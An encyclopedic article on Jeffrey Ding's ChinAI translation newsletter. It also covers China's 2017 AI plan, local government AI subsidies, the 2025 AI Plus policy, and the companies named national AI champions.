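# ChinAI Newsletter on China's AI industrial policy and national champions

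## The newsletter and the policy it covered

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, publishes translations of Chinese writing on artificial intelligence. Ding started it in 2018, as a graduate student at Oxford, and had reached issue 365 by mid-2026. In July 2017, less than a year before the first issue, China's State Council (the country's cabinet) issued its New Generation AI Development Plan ("the 2017 plan"), which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

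The foreign press covered the plan heavily. Two analysts of Chinese technology policy, Triolo and Goodrich (2018), complained in their essay *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already passed the United States. Ding (2019) agreed, writing in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that Western observers "consistently overinflate Chinese AI capabilities", partly because so few of them looked at Chinese companies' technical work.

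### From an Oxford internship to a newsletter

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three. His parents sent him to a Chinese school in an apartment basement for three hours every weekend, and he later majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa before going to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. In *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview, he said that he applied for an internship at a new Oxford centre for the governance of AI, which preferred interns who could read Chinese. His job was to write a report on China's AI development, which the university's Future of Humanity Institute published in March 2018 as *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018).

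While working on the report, Ding kept finding Chinese texts that hardly any Western analyst had used. One was a 500-page book on AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. He translated chapters of it and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them. The emails became weekly and then turned into the ChinAI newsletter.

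Early issues, such as Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* (issue 14), carried the line "weekly translations" at the top. By late 2019 the wording was "(sometimes) weekly", but Ding has kept up the pace, with eight issues in April and May 2026. A search for the name may also turn up MacroPolo's *The Data*, which belongs to a separate think-tank project that was also called ChinAI.

### How an issue works

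A typical issue opens with a feature translation. Ding gives the context, picks out the main points, adds his own view and links to the full text in a separate document. A short list of further reading follows, mostly in English, with a few sentences on why each item is worth the time.

ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) shows the newsletter's method. The Beijing city and Haidian district authorities had set up the academy a year before, and an anonymous contributor attended its first big conference and translated extracts from the speeches and slides. Ding then checked a claim by the dean of the academy's research institute that it had released the world's largest data set for object detection. He found that the paper came from Megvii, a facial recognition company, which had thanked the academy and two older funding programmes for their support.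 He wondered what the academy had contributed besides, perhaps, some more money. The issue's four recommended links included a history of Chinese AI from the 1950s to the 1980s and a document on AI ethics from an advisory board to the US Defense Department.

Ding took on contributors because severe neck pain in 2018 made him realize that he could not produce 10,000-word translations every week by himself. He pays them from paid subscriptions, which more than 100 readers had taken out by late 2019. Everyone gets the same issues whether they pay or not, though in 2019 Ding offered paying subscribers a document that sorted all the translations by subject.

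Every couple of months, readers choose the feature. In these "Around the Horn" issues, Ding previews ten recent Chinese articles and readers reply with the number of the one they want. Paying subscribers' votes count somewhat more. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, included a CAICT safety test of AI agents, a round table of companion-robot founders who worried about customers returning the robots, and an essay by a Xiamen University researcher on the political power of American AI companies.

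Ding translates government papers and CAICT reports, but much of the material comes from the technology press: Leiphone, jiqizhixin and QbitAI, which cover AI closely, and Huxiu, a business and technology site that publishes its users' writing as well as its own. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* added two more sources, a portal connected to a research centre on personal information protection and a unit of the web company Sohu that writes long human-interest stories. Some authors are individuals with their own followings. Issue 14 was devoted entirely to an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang.

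Ding scans the outlets he already follows, and he or his readers then pick what looks interesting, so a translated article cannot show how many people in China agree with it. But it can show that an informed person there made a certain argument, often with details that no English source had.

### The premise

Ding justifies the newsletter by pointing to what he calls a language asymmetry. He wrote in 2019 that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western developments, such as a DeepMind result or an opinion piece by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, within a day or two. Very little is translated in the other direction. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes his explanation: "Most Chinese researchers can read English", while few of their Western counterparts can read Chinese. Michael Chui, who interviewed Ding for McKinsey, had also noticed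 that Chinese developers read and help write English-language papers, while very few Western practitioners can keep up with what appears in Chinese, even when it is openly available.

Neither of them gives a count, so any judgment of the gap's size rests on experience rather than measurement, but its direction is hard to doubt.

Ding draws a further, more debatable conclusion from this. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, the description that accompanies the audio edition, Ding calls it a bet that on many questions about Chinese AI, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves". But people close to an industry also have reasons to flatter it or run down a competitor, and officials want to report progress. The conference issue shows both sides. The dean's speech was a good source on what the academy wanted people to believe, but Ding had to check the paper to find out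 who had done the work.

### What the 2017 plan set out

The State Council finished the plan on July 8, 2017 and released it on July 20. In the covering notice, translated in the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the Council tells all provincial governments and ministries to implement the plan carefully. They have to turn it into budgets and projects. The government already had a narrower AI policy, a 2016 document that promoted AI in areas such as smart homes, self-driving cars and robotics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of it as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*.

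Most English-language discussion of the plan relies on the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a translation project at the think tank New America. The plan opens with a franker assessment of Chinese AI than its reputation would suggest. The State Council ranked China second in the world in AI papers and patents and among the leaders in speech and image recognition, but conceded that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

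The targets come in three steps.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; a capacity to assess AI security |
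| 2030 | World-leading overall; China the primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete body of law and ethics |

The yuan figures are targets for the size of an industry, not a budget. One trillion yuan was about $148 billion at the exchange rate that China Daily (2017) used. To go from each core target to the next, the industry would have to grow by about 22% a year up to 2025 and 20% a year after that, which is fast but not outlandish for a young technology. The figures for related industries are harder to interpret because they rise fivefold between 2020 and 2025 and then only double. The State Council also did not define "related" or "core", so whoever defines them has considerable influence over whether China meets the targets.

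The plan does not commit any sum of public money. The State Council told officials to make full use of existing funds and to draw in private capital. One of the plan's four basic principles is that the market should dominate. Companies are to choose the technical route and lead on product standards, while government handles planning, policy support, security, regulation and ethics.

The body of the plan consists of six tasks. By far the most technical is to build an innovation system, with eight lines of basic theory (including swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing), eight key technologies, five kinds of shared platform and a drive to train and recruit researchers. Natural language processing, the field that has since produced large language models, is listed last of the eight technologies. Another task is economic and covers robots, vehicles and smart devices,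 the use of AI in factories, farms and banks, and the "fostering" of leading companies in fields such as drones and speech recognition. This task is the most relevant to national champions, the companies that a government singles out to lead an industry. It also calls for national AI industrial parks, an early form of the AI zones where local governments use subsidies, office space and services to concentrate companies.

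The State Council asked for AI in hospitals, schools, elder care, courts and city management, and for more of it in policing and surveillance, under the heading of an "intelligent society". The other tasks are to move technology between civilian and military users, to build networks, data resources and supercomputers, and to run a large state research programme. This programme, called "1 + N" in the plan, consists of one new AI megaproject for theory and common technologies, plus the AI-related parts of existing national projects in fields such as chips, brain science and quantum computing. The closing supporting measures include tax breaks for small companies, safety evaluation, retraining for workers and programming lessons in schools.

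The first two target dates have passed. The State Council has also issued a newer policy, available from CSET as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which runs to 2035 and emphasizes AI adoption across the economy.

### Who was to carry it out

The State Council left overall coordination to a national leading group on science reform and gave the daily work to the Ministry of Science and Technology. Murphy writes in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* that on November 15, 2017 the ministry held a kick-off meeting and launched an office with representatives from 15 ministries and commissions, and a 27-member advisory committee. The committee had 17 members of the national academies of science and engineering, five other researchers and professors, and five people from industry, who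 came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics. Murphy found Chinese press reports of only one later event that the whole committee attended, in February 2019. The committee may have been more active in private, but there is little evidence here that it steered the industry.

The science ministry is small, but Triolo and Goodrich considered it influential because it controlled most central government research funding. They considered the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency, equally influential because it could quickly give companies grants. In October 2017 the commission announced an AI industry alliance of more than 200 companies. Triolo and Goodrich noted that such alliances exist in many Chinese technology sectors and have a mixed record.

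The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology turned broad aims into product specifications in its action plan for 2018 to 2020, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The plan called for speech recognition in Chinese to reach 96% average accuracy across settings by 2020, and for translation between Chinese and English to exceed 85%. Medical imaging systems were to detect more than 95% of certain common diseases while missing fewer than 1%, two targets that are hard to reconcile. Chips used to train neural networks in data centres were to perform 128 trillion operations a second, at more than one trillion per watt. A director at CAICT told China Daily that this plan dealt more with the layout of the industry, while the July plan dealt more with technological breakthroughs.

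CAICT advises the industry ministry, helped to lead the 2017 alliance, and publishes many of the surveys and test results that outsiders use to judge Chinese AI. ChinAI often translates its work, which is reasonable because few organisations have better access. But when CAICT reports on how the industry is doing, it is reporting on a policy that its own ministry helps to run.

In the 2017 plan, the State Council asked local governments to build on their existing strengths, set up industrial clusters and run trials that other places could copy. By February 2018, Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu, Wuhan and several provinces had their own AI plans. Ding told McKinsey Global Institute that local and provincial governments account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology, and that they carry out much of its industrial policy. How far the 2017 plan governed their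 use of that money is disputed.

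## How far the 2017 plan directed local governments and their money

The four people who translated the 2017 plan into English disagreed about what it was. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* lists three views among them. One was that the plan continued a tradition of central planning and was "not a moonshot". Another was that its drafters were manoeuvring for position within the bureaucracy. The third was that a plan this detailed might end with China "surpassing the United States".

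Most later writers take one of two positions. Some hold that Beijing set a direction that local officials and companies followed. Others hold that provinces, cities and companies were already at work, and that the State Council put a national label on their efforts. Local spending is a good test of these positions. If Beijing led, spending should have picked up after July 2017 and gone to national aims. If Beijing was catching up, spending should have started earlier and gone to whatever each place already had.

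### The case that Beijing led

*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) gave the best-sourced version of the first view. Allen, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, company executives and heads of military AI research organisations. He concluded that the 2017 plan and Made in China 2025, an industrial policy from 2015, formed the core of a strategy that had Xi Jinping's sustained attention. In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, a format the leadership reserves for high-priority issues. Beijing does not publish a total for AI spending, but Allen considered it "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". Shanghai and Tianjin had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion).

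Private investment also shifted toward China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese start-ups' share of worldwide equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, exceeding the American share, partly because local governments were competing to become AI hubs. The State Council released the plan more than halfway through 2017, which weakens the rise as evidence of the plan's effect.

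Beijing can also lead without giving orders or providing the money. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan, a Carnegie fellow who used to report from China, describes such plans as a "call-and-response". He explains that the leadership announces a priority, and officials who visibly act on it can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. Companies and investors then rush in, hoping for subsidies. In 2018 he collected examples of officials responding to the AI plan. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved there. A district police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people on security cameras. Sheehan's argument is harder to refute than Allen's because it does not depend on how much Beijing spends.

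### The case that Beijing caught up

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding listed as myths the common beliefs that the State Council's plan started China's AI planning and that the country's approach was top-down and monolithic. In his view, the plan formalized a priority that was already widely known. For example, Tianjin's government announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the plan's release.

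Much of the 2017 plan's method was also old. In 2006 the State Council issued a long-term science plan that included 16 megaprojects and called for home-grown innovation. In February 2017 the government added AI to a newer list of megaprojects. Ding compared AI with biotechnology, where Beijing started with a modest research programme in the 1980s, then set up a coordinating body, and then declared the field a national priority with substantial funding.

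Officials who wanted to steer AI were dealing with much bigger companies than they had in biotechnology, and these companies had plans of their own. China's main science programme allocated about 1.5 billion yuan to biotechnology between 1986 and 2000, whereas Alibaba announced in October 2017 that it would invest $15 billion in AI-related research. The genomics company BGI, one of China's leading biotechnology companies, had raised $81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what Alibaba raised.

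The ministries also disagreed among themselves. The 2016 AI plan had charged four agencies with advancing the industry. The State Council's 2017 plan put the implementation office under one of them, the science ministry, and did not mention the other three. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations saw this as the science ministry's attempt to control high technology. By the time the office opened, the planning commission was involved again, and Ding expected the infighting to continue.

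Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, took the argument further and called the plan an "upgrade of existing local AI initiatives". The earliest provincial AI plans dated from 2009, and 14 provinces issued 20 of them in 2015 and 2016. All 14 issued more after July 2017. Zeng considered many of these to be old plans retitled to look like responses to Beijing's call, which could bring in central money.

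These numbers depend on what counts as an AI plan. Zeng's main example, Guangdong's February 2016 plan for "intelligent manufacturing", is close in subject to Made in China 2025, which the central government had issued nine months earlier. Allen cites a Tsinghua University analysis of policy documents which found that Made in China 2025 was the most important policy behind regional governments' AI plans. So some of the provinces that were ahead of the 2017 plan may have been following an earlier instruction from the central government. Zeng's dates are good evidence that provincial AI planning began before the 2017 plan, but they do not show that the provinces acted on their own.

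Zeng's evidence on motives is stronger. Local governments offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies to attract the same scarce researchers and companies. In 2018 more than eight of them held big AI conferences and competed to get internet entrepreneurs such as Alibaba's Jack Ma to speak. One of Zeng's interviewees complained of "irrational competition driven by GDP targets". A coordinated national programme would not have had provinces bidding against each other. It might also have cushioned the 2019 downturn, when funding for Chinese AI companies fell by 35% and 336 technology start-ups closed.

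### Hangzhou and Hefei

The most detailed local cases also come from Ding, who described them in a report for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, rather than in the newsletter.

Hangzhou AI Town opened on July 9, 2017, eleven days before the State Council released its plan. The zone was meant to connect Alibaba, Zhejiang University, graduates returning from abroad and local businesses. It is part of a larger science park that provincial leaders started after visits to Silicon Valley. The Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, has an office in the park to help companies register. In July 2017 the park offered up to 3 million yuan in settling-in money and 15 million yuan in office subsidies to attract AI talent.

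The town paid out 43 million yuan across 123 projects, according to its 2019 audit report. The projects ranged from sign-language translation to the analysis of city data. Each received an average of about 350,000 yuan (some $50,000), which would help a start-up with its rent or computing bills but would hardly determine what it worked on. The payments covered research, office costs and cloud services.

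Alibaba benefited from all three kinds of subsidy. Its subsidiary Chengying Shuju received the largest grants for research and for office costs, for a project that used big data to spot risks to public safety. Alibaba Cloud was a supplier to 25 of the 27 projects in the cloud category, in which the town subsidized start-ups' computing.

Ding wondered whether the town could develop beyond Alibaba, but he was pleased to find an itemized public account because it showed that something substantive was happening. Dai reports in *Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies* that the city government later offered up to 30 million yuan for a single project in areas such as open AI platforms and core algorithms. A grant of that size would equal 70% of what the town paid out in 2019.

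The opening date supports the view that Beijing was catching up, but less strongly than it might seem. Premier Li Keqiang had already put AI into the government's annual work report earlier in 2017, and the AI megaproject dated from February, so Hangzhou's officials could have known what was coming without seeing the final text. The accounts are better evidence. They show that public money in Hangzhou went largely to, or through, the company that already dominated the city, as it probably would have under any national plan.

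Ding's other example is China Speech Valley in Hefei, the home city of the speech recognition company iFlytek. Hefei, too, had its leading company long before the State Council had an AI plan. Ding concluded from the two cases that anyone who wants to know what the national strategy achieved has to start with local industries.

### Tianjin's fund and Sichuan's target

In May 2018, Tianjin followed its $5 billion fund with a much bigger one, the 100 billion yuan fund that Allen cited. Commentators compared this figure, often given as $15 billion, with US federal spending on AI research. In the Nesta report, Ding quotes a 2020 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, on why the comparison was wrong. The money did not appear to be an annual sum, to be specifically for research, to come from the central government, or even to be "an actual outlay of money".

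This weakens Allen's estimate of "tens of billions", because the only sums he gave to support it were the commitments from Tianjin and Shanghai. The total may still be that high, but these two announcements are not enough to establish it. For comparison, Ding's 2018 report said that government guidance funds, which local governments and state-owned companies set up, had invested more than $1 billion in start-ups.

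Yet the exaggeration is a sign of Beijing's influence. Ding quotes an analysis of the funds behind Made in China 2025, which found that local authorities overstate what they have raised "in order to signal compliance with central government policies". Tianjin's officials had a reason to announce a huge number only because it would please officials in Beijing.

Ding also considered Sichuan's target infeasible, because the province aimed for a core AI industry twice the size of Beijing's target although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI companies. Zeng's table gives both a target of 50 billion yuan by 2020. Ding and Zeng may have used different target years, but even a target equal to Beijing's would have been far-fetched for Sichuan.

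The 11 provincial-level governments in Zeng's table together promised a core AI industry of 344 billion yuan by 2020, more than double the State Council's target for the whole country. Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets were together enough to meet the national one. One widely cited estimate put the entire core industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019.

Because AI had no firm definition, officials could be generous about what they counted as AI, and companies could relabel themselves to match. Zeng cites a Deloitte report according to which "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to get state subsidies. That range is rhetorical, but it shows that some people in the industry had a low opinion of how companies were selected.

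### The Beijing Academy of AI

ChinAI's coverage of local spending includes issue 73, on the Beijing Academy of AI's 2019 conference. The academy's job was to carry out the city's own AI plan, with support from the science ministry, leading universities, and companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi. It planned to fund 300 researchers at about $71,000 each a year, or about $21 million a year once all were in place. The issue's anonymous contributor was impressed by the "immense efforts" of local governments to implement the 2017 plan.

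Ding was much less impressed. Besides objecting to the data set that turned out to be Megvii's work, he questioned the academy's plan to run ten laboratories jointly with companies, asking why Megvii or the online retailer JD.com would not simply team up with a university. He suspected that the academy's contribution to cutting-edge research was mostly publicity that let bureaucrats believe they were doing "cool AI things", though he thought better of its work on ethics and safety.

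The same issue gives a more favourable example, the Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Guangdong province opened in 2018 and the city of Shenzhen funds and manages. The laboratory was building a 100-petaflop computing system (100 million billion operations a second) that universities and small companies could use to train models, and it planned to increase that capacity tenfold. Ding saw real value in this but warned that the headline capacity included machines elsewhere, such as a server cluster in Hefei that had cost nearly 100 million yuan. Separate machines that share work over a network are not equivalent to one fast supercomputer.

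Both institutions did what the State Council had asked for, which is good evidence that cities took the plan seriously. Ding questioned what the money had bought, and this was clearer for Shenzhen's computers than for Beijing's joint laboratories.

### Can wasteful spending still pay off?

Defenders of the Chinese approach can concede nearly all of this. MacroPolo, which mapped local AI projects after 2017, expected some to fail and others to distort markets, but argued that together they gave Chinese AI companies "hundreds of nudges" and created new markets. A start-up that sells a mediocre system to a city gains a first customer and learns something about what customers need. Sheehan agrees that many of the projects were "bridges to nowhere", but argues that a campaign can still be worthwhile overall if the technology has enough uses.

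He bases this partly on having seen start-ups multiply and university AI research expand after the 2017 plan. Start-ups had also multiplied after the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015. He admits that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from the momentum an industry already had, and that officials sometimes take credit for what was happening anyway. Ding cites solar power as an example of local governments distorting a market through overinvestment, but the other side can point out that Chinese manufacturers came out of the glut with most of the world market.

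MacroPolo found that many of the local projects were expanding state surveillance, and that most promoted applications rather than basic research, where China was behind.

According to Sheehan, the plans worked mainly by convincing private investors that a sector was about to boom, and subsidies mattered less. The best start-ups tried to avoid government money because of the paperwork and entanglements that came with it. Private investors and local governments both had plenty of cash at the time, but that did not last.

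### AI Plus

On August 26, 2025, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. ChinAI translated an enthusiastic article about it from jiqizhixin (Synced), *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025), which describes the policy as more targeted and systematic than the 2017 plan. Under the policy, new smart devices and AI agents are to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Synced's writers thought these targets realistic because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months. But that trend only measures what agents can do, and a hospital or factory may take years to adopt technology that already works.

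Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the percentages apply to the six priority areas or to the whole economy, and got different answers. He considers the targets nearly impossible to meet and impossible to measure, and believes they are meant to send a signal. The planning commission drafted the policy, so the science ministry no longer has the central role it had in 2017. ChinAI recommended his analysis as a must-read in *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*, although Sheehan disagrees with Ding on a major point. Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is worse at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them. Sheehan thinks China has been very good at spreading them for 20 years and doubts only that the old methods will work now.

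The order of events resembled 2017. Premier Li Qiang launched the AI Plus initiative in his work report of March 2024, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*. Beijing's city government acted before the State Council gave details. Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) covers robotics, health care, education, propaganda and censorship. Shanghai also acted early. In July 2025, it offered to pay up to 30% of the cost of frontier research projects, capped at 50 million yuan, and up to half for strategically important projects, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

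Yicai Global's *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* also puts the revenue of the city's 394 larger AI companies at $16.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. At that rate, the whole package equals about 2% of their annual revenue. It could matter a great deal to a young chip or robotics company, but Shanghai's AI industry as a whole does not depend on it.

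Local governments also responded to the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. By March, at least 72 local governments had deployed its model, according to a Chinese think tank cited in Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). This often meant ordering an "all-in-one machine", a server with DeepSeek already installed, according to ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, a translation from Leiphone with Ding's commentary. Local governments and state-owned companies were the early customers, and in Ding's summary they wanted to "check a box". Few worked out which version of the model suited them or paid much attention to the software.

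Leiphone asked a range of people in the trade about repeat orders and found only one, from a research institute that had bought two more machines. Sales staff can misjudge a market, and a satisfied customer may not need a second server. But enquiries had also dropped from hundreds a day to little more than ten, so the first wave of buyers had not started a lasting trend.

### Local computing centres

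Local governments had less to spend by then because the housing slump had cut off a major source of income, selling land to developers. Sheehan cites an estimate that government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from a peak of $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. The richest cities were in better financial shape, and Sheehan concedes that they might prove the business case for the rest of the country. MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, observed that "cash-strapped local governments" were still joining AI Plus, and proposed judging the results by output per worker rather than the number of robots installed.

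Many local governments invested in computing centres. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* (issue 348, early 2026), a translation of Leiphone's review of 2025, covered the wider boom. It reported that interest in all-in-one machines had lasted about four months and that computing-power leasing had attracted fraud. Several cloud providers would share a contract, and one that did 20% of the work would book all the revenue to push up its share price. The manager of a financial leasing company told Leiphone that many listed companies had never intended to build a computing business.

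These stories are about companies rather than city governments, but they matter to any city deciding whether to build, because inflated revenue makes demand for computing look larger than it is.

*For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate*, a September 2026 commentary in the business magazine Caixin, describes officials who use subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres, hoping AI will do for their budgets what property once did. Investment is supposed to produce growth, and growth to produce revenue for more investment. The commentary calls this loop "a mirage" because AI differs from property in the jobs it creates, the consumption it drives and the way it pays for itself. A housing project employs many builders, and the people who move in buy furniture and appliances. A computing centre needs few staff once it is running. Special bonds add to the risk, since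 a local government is supposed to repay them from the project's income, and chips lose their value much faster than land.

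## The companies named as national champions

In November 2017, while local governments were handing out subsidies, the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to run the first national open innovation platforms. Each company is to build shared AI tools in one assigned field and let other companies use them. Meng and Dai, in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*, called the four China's "first batch of national champions" in AI.

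SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, joined them in 2018, and by August 2019 there were 15 platforms. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), each applicant had to specify its field in advance. The ministry then organised a team of experts to assess the applicant's technology and the results it expected from the platform.

A chosen company had to do research in its field, work with others in the industry, share data and open-source software, and support small businesses. The ministry also expected a progress report every year. In return, the company gained official endorsement and access to public systems and data, which the government had traditionally kept for state-owned companies.

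| Company | Year named | Field | What the government opened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 2017 | Autonomous driving | Space to test vehicles |
| Alibaba | 2017 | Smart cities | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | 2017 | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | 2017 | Speech | The court system |
| SenseTime | 2018 | Vision | Surveillance systems |

DigiChina mentions no fixed grant, so the value of the status depended mostly on what a company could do with this access.

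### The case for a national team

This kind of access can be worth more than a subsidy because it gives a company real data that its competitors may never see. iFlytek worked with Shanghai's courts on a system for handling cases, and with schools in ten provinces on speech recognition for grading oral exams. Tencent's medical platform offered people in Shenzhen remote screening for diabetic eye disease.

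The chosen companies could also shape their industries. A small company that built on Alibaba's city software had to use the interfaces Alibaba designed, so DigiChina calls the platform companies "de facto architects" of standards.

The Carnegie Endowment traces the government's approach to AI partly to its experience with 5G, where Huawei and ZTE had advanced under state-led development. Five years after the first four companies were named national champions, the Stockholm School of Economics (2022) still described government support for "a select number of leading AI companies."

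But the titles were not very exclusive. The ministry increased the number of champions from four to 15 in less than two years, and many of the companies competed in each other's assigned fields. DigiChina thought companies would probably have built such platforms without central planning, as leading AI companies had done elsewhere.

The titles also did not guarantee the government's goodwill. Gordon (2025) recounts in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley’s AI lead* that Beijing began a long campaign in 2020 to curb the technology sector, which some leaders considered too powerful and too irresponsible. New data privacy rules contributed to a sharp drop in the number of Chinese technology companies going public.

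### What Chinese critics found inside the giants

ChinAI's translations from 2018 raised a more basic doubt about how good these companies were at AI. Ding highlighted an essay on Tencent by Li Guofei, a writer respected among Chinese investors, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li wrote that the company's algorithms "still give a very imprecise profile of users" because its customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as their "private property". For example, the department that ran the advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, could not use the WeChat team's data. Li also found that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms.

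Li's main example weakens the idea that a company with a huge number of users automatically has an advantage in AI, because data that departments refuse to share cannot train a common system. The example is about advertising, so it does not show that Tencent's medical imaging was poor.

Tencent's management came to a similar conclusion. According to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat*, executives told employees that the company would have to become more collaborative to succeed in AI and cloud computing. Separate departments had served Tencent well before, since WeChat came out of internal rivalry. In December 2025, the company announced that it had put Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old former OpenAI researcher, in charge of new departments for AI infrastructure and large language models (Caixin, 2026).

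The other critique, "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI", published on Huxiu, compared Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. It argued that they had promoted a top-heavy industry, in which many companies sold AI applications but few produced chips or deep learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train neural networks.

If the author was right, the ministry's first list was a poor guide to technical depth. It included two companies that the author dismissed, Alibaba and Tencent, and left out Huawei. But the author set a demanding standard, since a company can be good at AI without making its own chips. The verdict also became dated quickly, because Alibaba and SenseTime had both released frameworks by late 2019. Few developers used the Chinese frameworks, though. Even Baidu's PaddlePaddle trailed its two American competitors by a factor of three to ten on various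 GitHub measures, according to DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?*

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Ding also questioned whether it made sense to assign AI companies to national teams at all. He traced the roots of Chinese AI to Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, Microsoft's largest research centre outside its headquarters. By its twentieth anniversary in 2018, the laboratory had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, and more than 500 of them were working at large companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. Microsoft benefited too, since Zhou Ming, one of the laboratory's first researchers, came from Tsinghua University and still worked for Microsoft two decades later.

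These numbers show that many people passed through Microsoft's laboratory, but not how much of their employers' later success came from what they had learned there. The laboratory also explains less about DeepSeek, which surprised the world in 2025, than about the companies of the 2010s. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes DeepSeek's recruits as recent graduates and doctoral students from top Chinese universities. Some of the company's engineers trained in the West, but Triolo told Gordon that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had sought out young people with no Western experience.

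### Police demand for facial recognition

The state had a stronger influence on the industry as a customer. Ding cited a list of China's top 100 AI companies by the consulting firm Yiou Intelligence, in which companies applying AI to security were the largest group. He attributed this to the government's interest in AI as a tool of "social governance", which made public security a major source of demand.

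SenseTime and Megvii, two of the most successful facial recognition start-ups, were involved in the government's efforts to police Xinjiang, a western region under mass surveillance. It emerged at a security trade fair in 2017 that Megvii had become an official technical supporter of Xinjiang's police video laboratory. Nearly 100 government agencies, experts and procurement companies attended the fair, and Ding saw such events as a way to export surveillance technology to Central Asia and beyond. He also warned against overestimating the systems in use, since facial recognition errors, the cost of cameras and a lack of computing power limited continuous tracking.

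Megvii was not one of the first five platform companies, and it got this role a year before SenseTime became one. So a company did not have to be on the science ministry's list to enter the police market.

SenseTime's later fundraising also owed little to its status as a national champion. *China AI player SenseTime files for Hong Kong IPO* (Burroughs, 2021) reports that the company raised more than $5.2 billion privately over seven years. It gave up a plan to list in New York after the US government blacklisted it and seven other Chinese AI start-ups over alleged contributions to human rights violations. GlobalCapital's *SenseTime launches HK$6bn IPO* reports that state-owned companies then backed its listing in Hong Kong. American sanctions may have pushed SenseTime towards state investors more than the platform scheme did.

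### Why the giants spent so little on AI

By 2025, critics were faulting the internet giants for low investment rather than weak technology. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* (issue 323) presents a Jinduan Research Institute article that compares American and Chinese companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had together spent 5.36 trillion yuan over five years, compared with 630 billion for seven leading Chinese internet companies. The American companies spent six times as much as the Chinese ones in 2020 and ten times as much in 2024.

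Jinduan's author considered US export controls on chips a minor cause and an "excuse", and blamed the companies' own choices. In 2024 Tencent used 168.1 billion yuan for share buybacks, dividends and debt repayment, more than double its capital expenditure that year.

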